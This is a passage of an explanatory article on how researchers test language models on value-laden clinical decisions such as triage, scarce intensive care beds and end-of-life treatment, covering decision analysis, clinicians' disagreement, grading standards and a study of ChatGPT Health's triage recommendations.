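# Language Models and Value-Laden Clinical Decisions in Triage, Scarce Treatment and End-of-Life Care

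## What makes a clinical decision a value judgement?

A clinical decision is value-laden when more than one option is medically defensible and the choice depends on how someone weighs competing goods. Doctors face such decisions when they rank patients in a crowded emergency department, when they consider switching off a ventilator, and when a patient turns down treatment that would probably save her life. Researchers now present these decisions to language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, to test how they handle ethical conflict. The decisions have serious consequences for real patients, and researchers can compare the models' answers with clinicians' own judgements.

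Rosa Edelmira Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness in Spain, needed surgery for a uterine fibroid. She accepted the operation but refused blood on religious grounds, and put the refusal in writing. After heavy bleeding, she agreed to move to a Madrid hospital known for managing patients without transfusion. According to *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, in the University of Milano-Bicocca's Law and Pluralism case-law collection, the staff there did not check the national register of advance directives. They asked a judge for authorisation, operated, and transfused her several times. She was conscious when she arrived, but nobody told her of the plan, and she learned of the transfusions the next day.

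In September 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Spain had violated a Jehovah's Witness's right to private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. The Court faulted how the decision about her treatment was made. According to its *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the duty judge lacked essential information about her documented wishes, and nobody could correct this because neither she nor anyone close to her knew of the ruling. The Court accepted that the doctors acted from an "overriding concern to ensure the effective treatment" of their patient, as quoted in Religion Clause's *European Court Says Spain Violated Rights of Jehovah's Witness* (2024).

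Everyone involved could have agreed on the medical facts. Doctors are the right people to judge how likely the patient was to die without a transfusion, because that is a factual question. But whether surviving with a transfusion is better than a higher risk of dying without one is a question of value, and so is who should decide it.

Decision analysis, a method that medicine took up in the 1950s, keeps the factual part and the value part in separate terms. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe it as disentangling probabilities from utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is to someone. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

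EU(option) = Σ p(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

In an invented example, surgery with a blood transfusion offers a 95% chance of survival, and surgery without one offers 60%. Death has a value of 0, survival without a transfusion has a value of 1, and survival after an unwanted transfusion has a value of *u*. Transfusion has the higher expected value when 0.95*u* is greater than 0.60, or when *u* is above about 0.63. A surgeon who sees nothing wrong with transfusion sets *u* at 1 and transfuses. A patient whose faith forbids it might set *u* at 0.05 and would refuse, even if her chance of survival without blood fell to 10%. Better survival data would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about the value of surviving after an unwanted transfusion.

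Researchers can measure *u*, within limits. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for certain in an impaired state and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability *p* and death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference between the two, and that value of *p* is the utility of the impaired state. Yu and colleagues warn that people's answers change with how the question is framed, and that no procedure reconciles the utilities of competing parties. The formula also doesn't specify whose *u* to use.

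### The four principles

Most writing in medical ethics describes these conflicts using four principles from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy requires clinicians to leave a person's choices free of controlling interference, to inform her and to make sure she understands. Beneficence is the duty to do good, to prevent or remove harm, and to weigh an action's likely benefits against its harms. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. (These three definitions follow the summary in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*.) Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, burdens and costs.

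*Medical, ethical, and legal aspects of end-of-life dilemmas* (2021), an article in the Cleveland Clinic's journal, describes a hypothetical case in which beneficence and autonomy conflict. A 22-year-old woman with severe asthma needs a breathing tube at once, but she says she is sick of living with the disease and wants no more treatment. Her doctor judges that she has the capacity to decide and understands that she may die. Beneficence favours the tube, since the attack may be reversible and she is young, while autonomy favours withholding it because she has refused. The article recommends finding out why she is refusing and offering a trial of ventilation, with a promise to stop if it becomes too burdensome. If she still says no, the team should honour her refusal.

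The framework does not require autonomy to come first everywhere, as it does in that answer. Beauchamp and Childress hold that each principle is binding only prima facie, meaning that a weightier moral consideration can override it in a given situation. They say they "never use an a priori ranking". This is partly because, when writing the book, they found they could agree on a list of principles without agreeing on the underlying theory. Beauchamp leaned towards judging actions by their consequences and Childress towards judging them by rules of duty. They also doubted that anyone could defend a fixed order. An order that always put autonomy first would stop a health authority from isolating a contagious person who objects, while one that always put beneficence first would let surgeons transfuse any competent adult against her will.

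Others do rank the principles, but they disagree about the order. The British medical ethicist Raanan Gillon, who long promoted the framework, granted in *Medical ethics* (1994) that the principles "do not provide ordered rules". He later argued in *Ethics needs principles* that respect for autonomy should be "first among equals". *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* gives priority to nonmaleficence, using the example of a patient in minor pain who asks for a massive dose of morphine. It calls that priority commonly agreed, which can hardly be right if Gillon puts autonomy first.

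The main criticism of the framework is that it cannot settle a decision because it does not rank its principles. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that because no moral theory ties the principles together, there is "no unified guide to action". *Compassionate Principlism* concludes that anyone who reaches a definite decision using the framework has brought in values from outside it. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* repeats Clouser and Gert's harsher claim that the principles are "merely names" for a collection of things to consider. Beauchamp and Childress reply that specification and balancing connect the principles to cases. Specification narrows a principle into a rule for a type of situation, such as the rule that an informed adult with capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment. Balancing means weighing the principles that still conflict in a particular case.

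The reply deals with the charge that the principles are too abstract to use. It does less to address the role of values from outside the principles, because two conscientious people can balance the same principles and reach different conclusions. Marking a model's answer right or wrong therefore requires more than the four principles, though they can be used to describe which considerations the answer favoured.

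### The decisions that the tests use

Emergency triage means sorting patients by urgency. Whether a patient is having a heart attack is a question of fact, but the person sorting seldom knows the answer and has to set a threshold for rating a case as urgent. A cautious threshold produces over-triage, rating people as more urgent than they are, which fills beds and costs money. A relaxed threshold produces under-triage, which misses emergencies. Where to set the threshold depends on how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, and that is a value judgement that medical tests cannot settle.

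When treatment is scarce, as when two patients need the last intensive care bed, justice becomes the main concern, and people disagree about whether it favours the sickest patient, the one most likely to survive, or the youngest. Age already affects these decisions in practice. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study of eleven European intensive care units in which refusals rose with patients' age. Yet the difference in mortality between admitted and refused patients was greatest among those over 65, which suggests that some of the patients refused would have benefited considerably from admission.

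Other decisions concern life-sustaining treatment, such as ventilation or dialysis, without which the patient would probably die soon. Withholding means not starting or not increasing the treatment, and withdrawing means stopping it. Sviri and colleagues report that most contemporary ethical frameworks treat the two as morally equivalent, although withdrawing can feel harder. They also distinguish both from euthanasia, in which a doctor gives a drug to end the patient's life at the patient's request.

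By the time these questions come up, many patients can no longer answer them, and a surrogate decides instead. The usual standard is substituted judgment, in which the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows what that was, the decision rests on the patient's best interests. The Cleveland Clinic paper calls a patient who can speak for herself the gold standard, substituted judgment silver and best interests bronze. Its example of a best-interests decision is the care of a 78-year-old woman with severe dementia and septic shock who has no directive, family or friends. In a systematic review that Sviri and colleagues cite, surrogates wrongly predicted patients' wishes in a third of cases. Patients' wishes also change. In another study, more than a third of outpatients with advanced heart, lung or kidney disease changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation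 at least once within a year.

### Clinicians differ, and differ by place

Trained clinicians in different countries make these decisions differently, so there is no consensus among them that could settle what a good answer is. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covered 12,850 patients in 199 intensive care units in 36 countries who had died or had their treatment limited. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 52.8% of these patients in Northern Europe and 5.8% in Latin America. In Africa, 65.4% died after a failed attempt at resuscitation, compared with 3.7% in Northern Europe. Factors associated with limiting treatment included the country's end-of-life legislation, region, and the patient's age and diagnosis.

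How doctors treat patients depends on their resources and legal risk as well as their values, so asking what they would want for themselves gives a better indication of those values. In *Physicians' preferences for their own end of life*, Mroz, Dierickx and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors online in eight jurisdictions between May 2022 and February 2023. They received 1,157 usable responses from general practitioners, palliative care physicians and other specialists who often see dying patients. Respondents imagined themselves in two situations. In one, they had terminal cancer, severe pain, a clear mind and at most two weeks to live. In the other, they had Alzheimer's disease and no longer recognised their family. They then rated a series of practices on a four-point scale from "not at all a good option" to "a very good option", assuming each was legal where they worked.

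Nearly all respondents agreed about life support. In the cancer scenario, 0.5% considered resuscitation a good or very good option for themselves, and 0.8% said the same of mechanical ventilation. Respondents were almost evenly divided on assisted dying, with 54.2% in favour of euthanasia for cancer and 51.5% for Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the percentages by place. In physician-assisted suicide, the doctor supplies the drug and the patient takes it.

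| Jurisdiction | Legal position at the time of the survey | Euthanasia, cancer | Assisted suicide, cancer | Euthanasia, Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Euthanasia, since 2002 | 80.8 | 25.3 | 67.4 |
| Canada | Both, since 2016 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Victoria, Australia | Both, since 2019 | 59.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Oregon, US | Assisted suicide, since 1997 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| Queensland, Australia | Law passed, not yet in force | 57.3 | 59.6 | 51.1 |
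| Wisconsin, US | Neither | 42.2 | 49.7 | 46.1 |
| Georgia, US | Neither | 38.7 | 43.9 | 37.4 |
| Italy | No statute; a court ruling allows assisted suicide in narrow cases | 37.9 | 35.4 | 39.3 |

In a regression that adjusted for religion, specialty, age and other traits, physicians in places where euthanasia and assisted suicide were both legal (Belgium was counted among these) had about three times the odds of favouring euthanasia in the cancer scenario as physicians where neither was available (odds ratio 3.1, 95% confidence interval 2.2 to 4.4). Preferences also tracked the form that the law permits. Belgian doctors favoured euthanasia and showed little support for assisted suicide, while doctors in Oregon, where only assisted suicide is legal, preferred it to euthanasia.

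A survey taken at one time cannot show whether legalising assisted dying changed doctors' views, and electorates that already approve of the practice are more likely to legalise it. Mroz and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a practice makes it seem normal, and the contrast between Belgium and Oregon fits that explanation. Queensland gives some reason for doubt, because support there was almost as high as in Victoria even though Queensland's law had yet to take effect. The researchers recruited through professional bodies, mailing lists and social media, so people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and the percentages do not represent all doctors in each place. What a doctor wants for herself is also not the same as what she advises a patient, although Mroz and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians' own preferences influenced how they interpreted patients'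 wishes.

National differences other than law could also matter. Wozniak, Tabah and colleagues (2024), in *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients*, examined 519 deaths after hospital-acquired bloodstream infections. After adjusting for differences between centres, they found that a decision to forgo treatment was associated with only two of the factors they tested, the patient's age and the share of national income spent on health. They did not test legislation. Practice also varies widely within a single country. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* cites an analysis of 141 American units in which the share of patients arriving with treatment limits already in place ranged from under 1% to 20.9% after risk adjustment, and the units' measurable characteristics did not explain the spread.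 Physicians on a single panel also disagree when they read identical cases.

### How a model comes to recommend something

Given a description of the case, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets those probabilities. Yu and colleagues divide the training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which its developers choose and filter. In fine-tuning, paid contractors write example answers for it to imitate, and raters rank its outputs. The developers use the rankings to train a second system, the reward model, to score new answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

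A model's answer can imply a value for *u* even if nobody enters one. In the invented example above, recommending transfusion makes sense only if *u* is above 0.63 or if someone other than the patient is entitled to decide. Any definite recommendation in a value-laden case implies some such weighting, whether or not the model mentions it. This is a weaker claim than that the model has values in the way a doctor does, since it might answer differently if the same case were worded differently.

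Simple formulas carry values too. Yu and colleagues give the example of the standard equation for estimating kidney function, which until 2021 included an adjustment for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, but critics objected that it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant. With a language model, a user can also easily change how values are weighted. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short but had no clear hormone deficiency, and whose doctor had to decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. They told the model to respond as the physician, then the insurer, then the parents, and it adopted each perspective although the facts stayed the same. This demonstration used one case and a model that is now outdated, and it does not show whose perspective a model takes when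 nobody assigns it one.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a triage decision made without a clinician. In a March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, nearly a fifth of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and about as many said they had no regular provider.

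Doctors use AI more than their patients do, and mostly for other purposes. The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of physicians used it in their practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. In the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 39% of physicians use it to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% use it for help with diagnosis. A summary of standards of care for dying patients isn't neutral, because those standards differ between countries and the summary has to start from one of them.

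## How can a model's answer be graded when clinicians disagree?

Researchers grade a model by comparing its answer with a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. For a diagnosis, that might be a biopsy result. Value-laden decisions have no equivalent, so researchers use an examination's answer key, a written protocol, the decisions of one expert or a panel, or experts' ratings of the model's reasoning. Some use no reference and only compare models with one another. The same answers can score well by one standard and badly by another.

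### Examination keys and written protocols

Medical examinations include ethics questions with a single correct answer. In a sample question for the US licensing examination, a 67-year-old man with end-stage pancreatic cancer will die within hours unless he goes on a ventilator. His wife says he recently told her he would never want one, but he did not complete any paperwork, and his daughter insists on ventilation. The candidate must pick the doctor's most appropriate action. Examiners can set questions like this because law and professional guidance have settled how doctors should handle many such conflicts, firmly enough for the answers to be taught.

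In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, Zelenski (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, on 200 such questions from commercial question banks. 130 of the questions were for medical students and 70 were for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. Zelenski asked each question at least three times, each time in a new browser window, and counted the most frequent answer. GPT-4o got 140 right (70%) and Claude Sonnet 4 got 180 (90%). The question banks report an average of about 71% for human test takers, but they don't disclose who those people are or how they calculate the figure.

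A high score means that a model's answers match what the profession teaches. This is useful to check, because a model that got the basic rules of consent wrong would give dangerous advice. But some of the questions have little to do with ethics, such as one that asks how long doctors let patients speak before interrupting them, and Zelenski warns that none of the questions is a validated measure of ethical reasoning.

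An examination key typically errs by treating a contestable answer as settled. In one question, an unconscious man with low blood pressure and no advance directive is receiving a transfusion when his next of kin asks the doctors to stop on religious grounds. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended continuing until he was stable, because death is irreversible. In another, it rejected that option as a violation of his autonomy. Conscientious doctors could defend either position, but the key marks only one as correct. Claude changed its answer between runs on 19 of the 200 questions and GPT-4o on 30, and taking the most frequent answer removes this variation from the score. When Claude was wrong, it usually chose the wrong answer that was most popular with human test takers (17 times out of 20). Those 17 errors could reflect common misconceptions or debatable keys, and the score does not show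 which.

A model's answer can be graded against a written protocol, which sets out the correct response before a case arises. After a disaster, for example, responders sort the injured using a few quick checks, such as whether a person can walk and is breathing. The TRIAGE benchmark grades models against rules of this kind. A high score means that the model applies the rules correctly, which is what a service that has adopted them would want. But the protocol's writers have already made the value judgements, and a justified departure from their rules counts as a mistake.

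Protocols and laws also vary by place. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes MedES, a benchmark that applies the same penalty to an open-ended answer whether it contains a factual error or violates law or ethical norms. Under this rule, graders using Belgian law would pass advice on euthanasia that graders using Italian law would fail.

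### One expert or a panel

Researchers can also ask one clinician to decide the test cases and count how often a model makes the same choices. Isaac Kohane, a physician and researcher at Harvard, has tested models this way. A close match means the model could stand in for that clinician, which is useful if she is the one who will rely on it. But her eccentricities become part of the standard.

Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, gave the same Alzheimer's case to four experts, a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four aimed to bring the parties to a consensus, but they differed in how they assessed the case and what they recommended. If a model had been graded against one of these experts, its grade would have depended on which one the researchers picked.

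Disagreement with a single expert can also look like a model's mistake. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated a published triage test and asked a physician to review some of the models' answers. For 15 contested answers, the team then asked the physician what would have been appropriate. The physician's choice fell within the test's accepted range in only six of them. Some recorded errors were therefore disputes between clinicians, though the team deliberately chose difficult examples, so the result doesn't estimate how often the test's key is wrong.

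Using a panel reduces the influence of any one person. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, for example, compares models with a consensus of physicians on cases about patient autonomy. If the standard is the panel's majority answer, a high score means that the model usually sides with the larger group. This standard tends to err by marking defensible minority views as wrong. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 dilemmas to 25 US physicians, and in 24 of them neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Grading by the majority answer would mark at least eight of the 25 physicians wrong on each of those 24 dilemmas. A model with a perfect score would agree with the majority more often than the average panel member did.

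Counting matching answers overstates how far people agree, because two people who answered at random would still match sometimes. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors each answer yes or no in ten cases and match in eight. If each says yes half the time, chance alone would produce about five matches. They have achieved three of the five further matches that were possible, so kappa is 3/5, or 0.6. In general:

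κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that. It depends on how often each answer comes up. If each doctor says yes in nine cases out of ten, chance alone would produce 8.2 matches on average, and the same eight matches give a kappa of about −0.1. A low kappa can therefore come from cases that mostly get the same answer, as well as from deep disagreement. Kappa was 0.244 among the physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study. Chandak and colleagues wrote their cases to put values in conflict, so doctors presumably agree more than this in everyday practice.

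Kappa describes a whole set of cases. Decision entropy describes how evenly opinion divides on one. If a proportion *p* of respondents chooses one of two options, the entropy is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When 25 physicians split 18 to 7, *p* is 0.72 and the two terms are about 0.341 and 0.514, so the entropy is about 0.855. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, a 24 to 1 split gives 0.24, and a 13 to 12 split gives almost 1. The median in Chandak and colleagues' panel was 0.855, so a typical case divided the physicians 18 to 7. Entropy does not depend on which option was more popular, so a model that chose the minority's option in 72% of its runs would have the same entropy as the panel.

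Some researchers use the panel's full spread of answers as the standard. If a case split the panel 18 to 7, a model does well when about 72% of its repeated answers favour the majority's option. A high score would mean that the model's answers collectively represent the panel's range of opinion, but also that two patients in identical situations could get opposite advice by chance, which is hard to recommend in medical practice. The typical error with this standard is to treat all disagreement as reasonable, when some of the seven physicians may have misread the case. Each physician in Chandak and colleagues' panel answered each case only once, so their data do not show whether an answer came from a lapse of attention or a settled conviction.

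An 18 to 7 split also doesn't show how strongly the physicians disagree. All 25 might consider both options acceptable and have only a slight preference, or each group might think the other is making a grave mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable. They tested the idea outside medicine, on five commercial models that rated online comments for toxicity. The model that looked best by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. In a clinical test, a model would pass if it chose any option that the panel considered acceptable. Such a test would catch only answers outside the range of reasonable opinion, which may be all that a pass mark can fairly do.

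### Rating the reasoning

Experts who would decide a case differently may still agree on whether an argument is sound, so a model can be graded on its written reasoning instead of its decision. Balas and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of this kind, now of historical interest, in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*. They asked six ethicists to rate GPT-4's responses to eight vignettes. The average over six measures was 4.1 out of 5. The clarity scores raised the average (4.7 for technical and 4.4 for non-technical), while depth and acceptability each got 3.8. The ethicists thought GPT-4 identified the main issues but missed nuances and misapplied some principles.

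In *From bytes to bedside exploring AI in medical ethics* (2023), a blog post about the study, Balas gave the example of GPT-4 sometimes equating a person's emotional state with their capacity to make decisions. A clinician who reasoned like that could override a refusal just because the patient was upset. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno concluded in *Large language models in medical ethics* (2024), a reply to the study, that such models are useful but not expert.

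Grading the reasoning instead of the decision did not remove the disagreement, because the six ethicists did not agree closely on their ratings either. Their intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on numerical ratings roughly as kappa does for categories, was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.71.

A high rating means that experts found an answer well argued, but they may be rewarding good prose. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher and newspaper columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would not decide the result.

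Another precaution is to list in advance what a good answer should contain. *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,466 open-ended cases from the American Medical Association's ethics journal, each with three to eight points drawn from the published expert commentary. An answer gets full, half or no credit for each point. This makes grading more consistent, though an answer that mentions everything may score higher than a shorter one that gets the central conflict right.

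The benchmark also has 2,182 multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so the two standards can be compared. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7 out of 100 on the open-ended cases. Google's much smaller Gemma3-27B scored 65.5% and 40.1. Most models did worse on the open-ended cases, and Hong and colleagues conclude that models know ethics but struggle to apply it. That does not follow from the scores alone, because the percentage of correct choices and the share of rubric points are different scales. The gap between models is more informative, and o3 led Gemma by about 9 points under the answer key but about 41 under the rubric.

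Hong and colleagues used a language model to award the points, since experts could not have graded so many answers. To check it, three clinical experts graded 480 responses. The experts' intraclass correlation with one another was 0.67, and the automated grader's correlation with their average was 0.71. Hong and colleagues present this as slightly better than human consistency, but an average of three experts' scores is steadier than any one expert's, so a high correlation with it should be easier to achieve. They also acknowledge that their grader may score fluent answers as well reasoned when they are not.

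*MedConstBench* (2026) uses language models instead of expert graders. Ten open-source models respond to 400 clinical dilemmas, and nine of the same ten score each response on 12 criteria. A high score means that other models rated the answer highly, and adding more models will not correct any bias they share.

### Comparing models without a reference answer

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) measured how far models differ, without judging which answers are right. They wrote 60 dilemmas, each with a short scenario and a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Only 20 concerned clinical practice, while another 20 concerned technology and AI, 10 research ethics, and 10 public health and policy. The median scenario was 18 words long, the length of this invented one: "A ventilated patient with no directive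 is unlikely to recover. Her son asks the team to stop treatment." A doctor would also want to know how unlikely recovery was, what the patient used to say about such situations, and whether the rest of the family agreed.

The researchers ran each of five models three times on each case. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to 0, which reduces variation between runs but does not always eliminate it. They also asked each model to give a reason for its answer and rate its confidence in it from 0 to 1.

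| Model | Endorsed the action (% of answers) | Same answer in all three runs (% of cases) | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4 | 85 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4 | 100 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 95 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 90 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16.7 | 100 | 0.80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer one case, which left 59 for comparing the models. With five models, there were ten pairs and 590 comparisons, and the paired models gave the same answer in 466 of them (79.0%). Given how often the models answered "no", chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Kappa was 0.55, which Mitsuyama and colleagues describe as moderate.

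Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Its answer was the odd one out in 13 of the 19 cases that split four to one, and the only statistically significant differences in endorsement rates involved it. The other four models all agreed in 45 of the 59 cases. Agreement was higher on cases the researchers had rated as hard (80.0%) than on easy ones (75.3%), although there were only eight hard cases.

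Mitsuyama and colleagues say their audit does not measure ethical correctness. They defined no right answers, so a yes shows only that a model endorsed the proposed action, which may be wise in one case and wrong in another. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had identical endorsement rates, but two models could reach the same rate by endorsing different actions. Consistency is not evidence of correctness either, since Llama never changed an answer but disagreed with the other models most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest median confidence but changed its answer between runs in a tenth of cases, so stated confidence did not track consistency.

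High agreement in an audit like this would mean that a hospital's choice of model made little difference to the recommendations it got. It would not show that the recommendations were correct, because models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake. Models can also agree for different reasons. The researchers compared the models' explanations in seven cases where all five said no, and the main justifications differed materially in two. None of the three researchers who wrote and reviewed the cases was a trained ethicist, and they recommend independent ethical review before anyone relies on the set more widely.

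### What forced choice gains and loses

Mitsuyama and colleagues made models answer yes or no, and Chandak and colleagues made them choose between two recommendations. Forced choice is useful mainly because it makes answers comparable. If one doctor recommends a ventilator, another wants a family meeting and another would wait a day, nobody can calculate their agreement without first deciding which of these count as the same answer. Like the standard gamble, forced choice also makes people reveal which of two goods they would give up for the other, which they can avoid when a compromise is available.

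In practice, though, the compromise is often the best answer, as with the trial of ventilation that the Cleveland Clinic article recommended for the young woman with asthma. A test that offered only "intubate" and "do not intubate" would leave out that option. Ethics consultants don't always choose a side. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, examined more than ten years of consultations at a German university hospital where the ethics service acts as a facilitator and treats recommendations as optional.

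Chandak and colleagues tried to write cases that forced a choice. They ruled out obvious third options, made the decision hard to defer, and stated the wishes of the patient or surrogate. When they removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options, so the instruction was not what made the models choose. But the prompt still listed two options, and a model that asked a question would have received no reply.

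Models are less likely to give a definite answer when a case leaves important facts open. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 triage vignettes. The original test required a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. In that format, the models under-triaged the four clear emergencies in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in the words a patient would use and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they required a single-letter answer to the same rewritten cases.

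The free-text answers explain much of the difference. The graders, which were also language models, put every answer that counted as under-triage in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient was to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. The graders had to assign each conditional plan a single letter.

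Forced choice can also make a model look worse. In an asthma case from the same researchers' first experiment, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time in both formats. Because each format produced a fresh response, the experiments cannot establish how much of the difference came from changes in the advice and how much came only from the scoring.

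Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a test in which the patient's replies are scripted in advance, so that models can ask questions and those that ask for the same information get the same answer. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the research, including their own.

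## How do models weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how it triaged patients. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it under-triaged more than half of the clear emergencies. The result started an argument about whether the tool had failed to identify the danger these patients were in, or had identified it but set too high a threshold for sending them to hospital.

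### The test of ChatGPT Health

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied four details in each of the 60 versions: the patient's race, their sex, whether they repeated someone else's mistaken opinion (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether a problem with insurance, transport or work made it hard to get care. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 variations per version and 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

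Three physicians set the reference standard using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They chose a single correct level for half of the vignettes. For the other half, which the researchers called edge cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct (%) | Under-triaged (%) | Over-triaged (%) |
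|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2 | – | 64.8 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 21.9 |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4 | 51.6 | – |

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes based on only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). According to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, ChatGPT Health missed the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. All five ketoacidosis misses occurred when the prompt included laboratory results. In a later check on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it missed none in 128 responses. Pooling all six scenarios gives a miss rate of 17%, so the 52% figure (33 of 64) mostly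 reflects one asthma scenario.

A referee made a similar objection in the journal's peer review file, and added that 960 responses do not amount to 960 separate tests if details like race and sex hardly affect the output. Both points are fair. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the small number of emergencies limits the precision of their estimate, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could have harmed real patients.

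ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that it had detected the danger. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then noted that he could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within two days. In some ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition correctly but did not advise going to hospital. In edge cases, where the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

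ChatGPT Health's tendency to under-refer was specific to the emergency department. It told most of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Across the 480 responses in the table, it under-triaged 9.0% and over-triaged 24.8%. Both rates are within the ranges reported in the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2% to 17.2% for under-triage and 8% to 29% for over-triage), although the studies it covers defined these errors differently.

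### When is a referral worth it?

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed the test. They argue that a triage decision combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. Nobody had told ChatGPT Health how to weigh these errors, so its answers reflected a weighting nobody had chosen.

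Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care. A missed emergency costs *M*, an unnecessary referral costs *F*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Referring the patient is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not referring is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Referral is the cheaper option when:

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

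which rearranges to:

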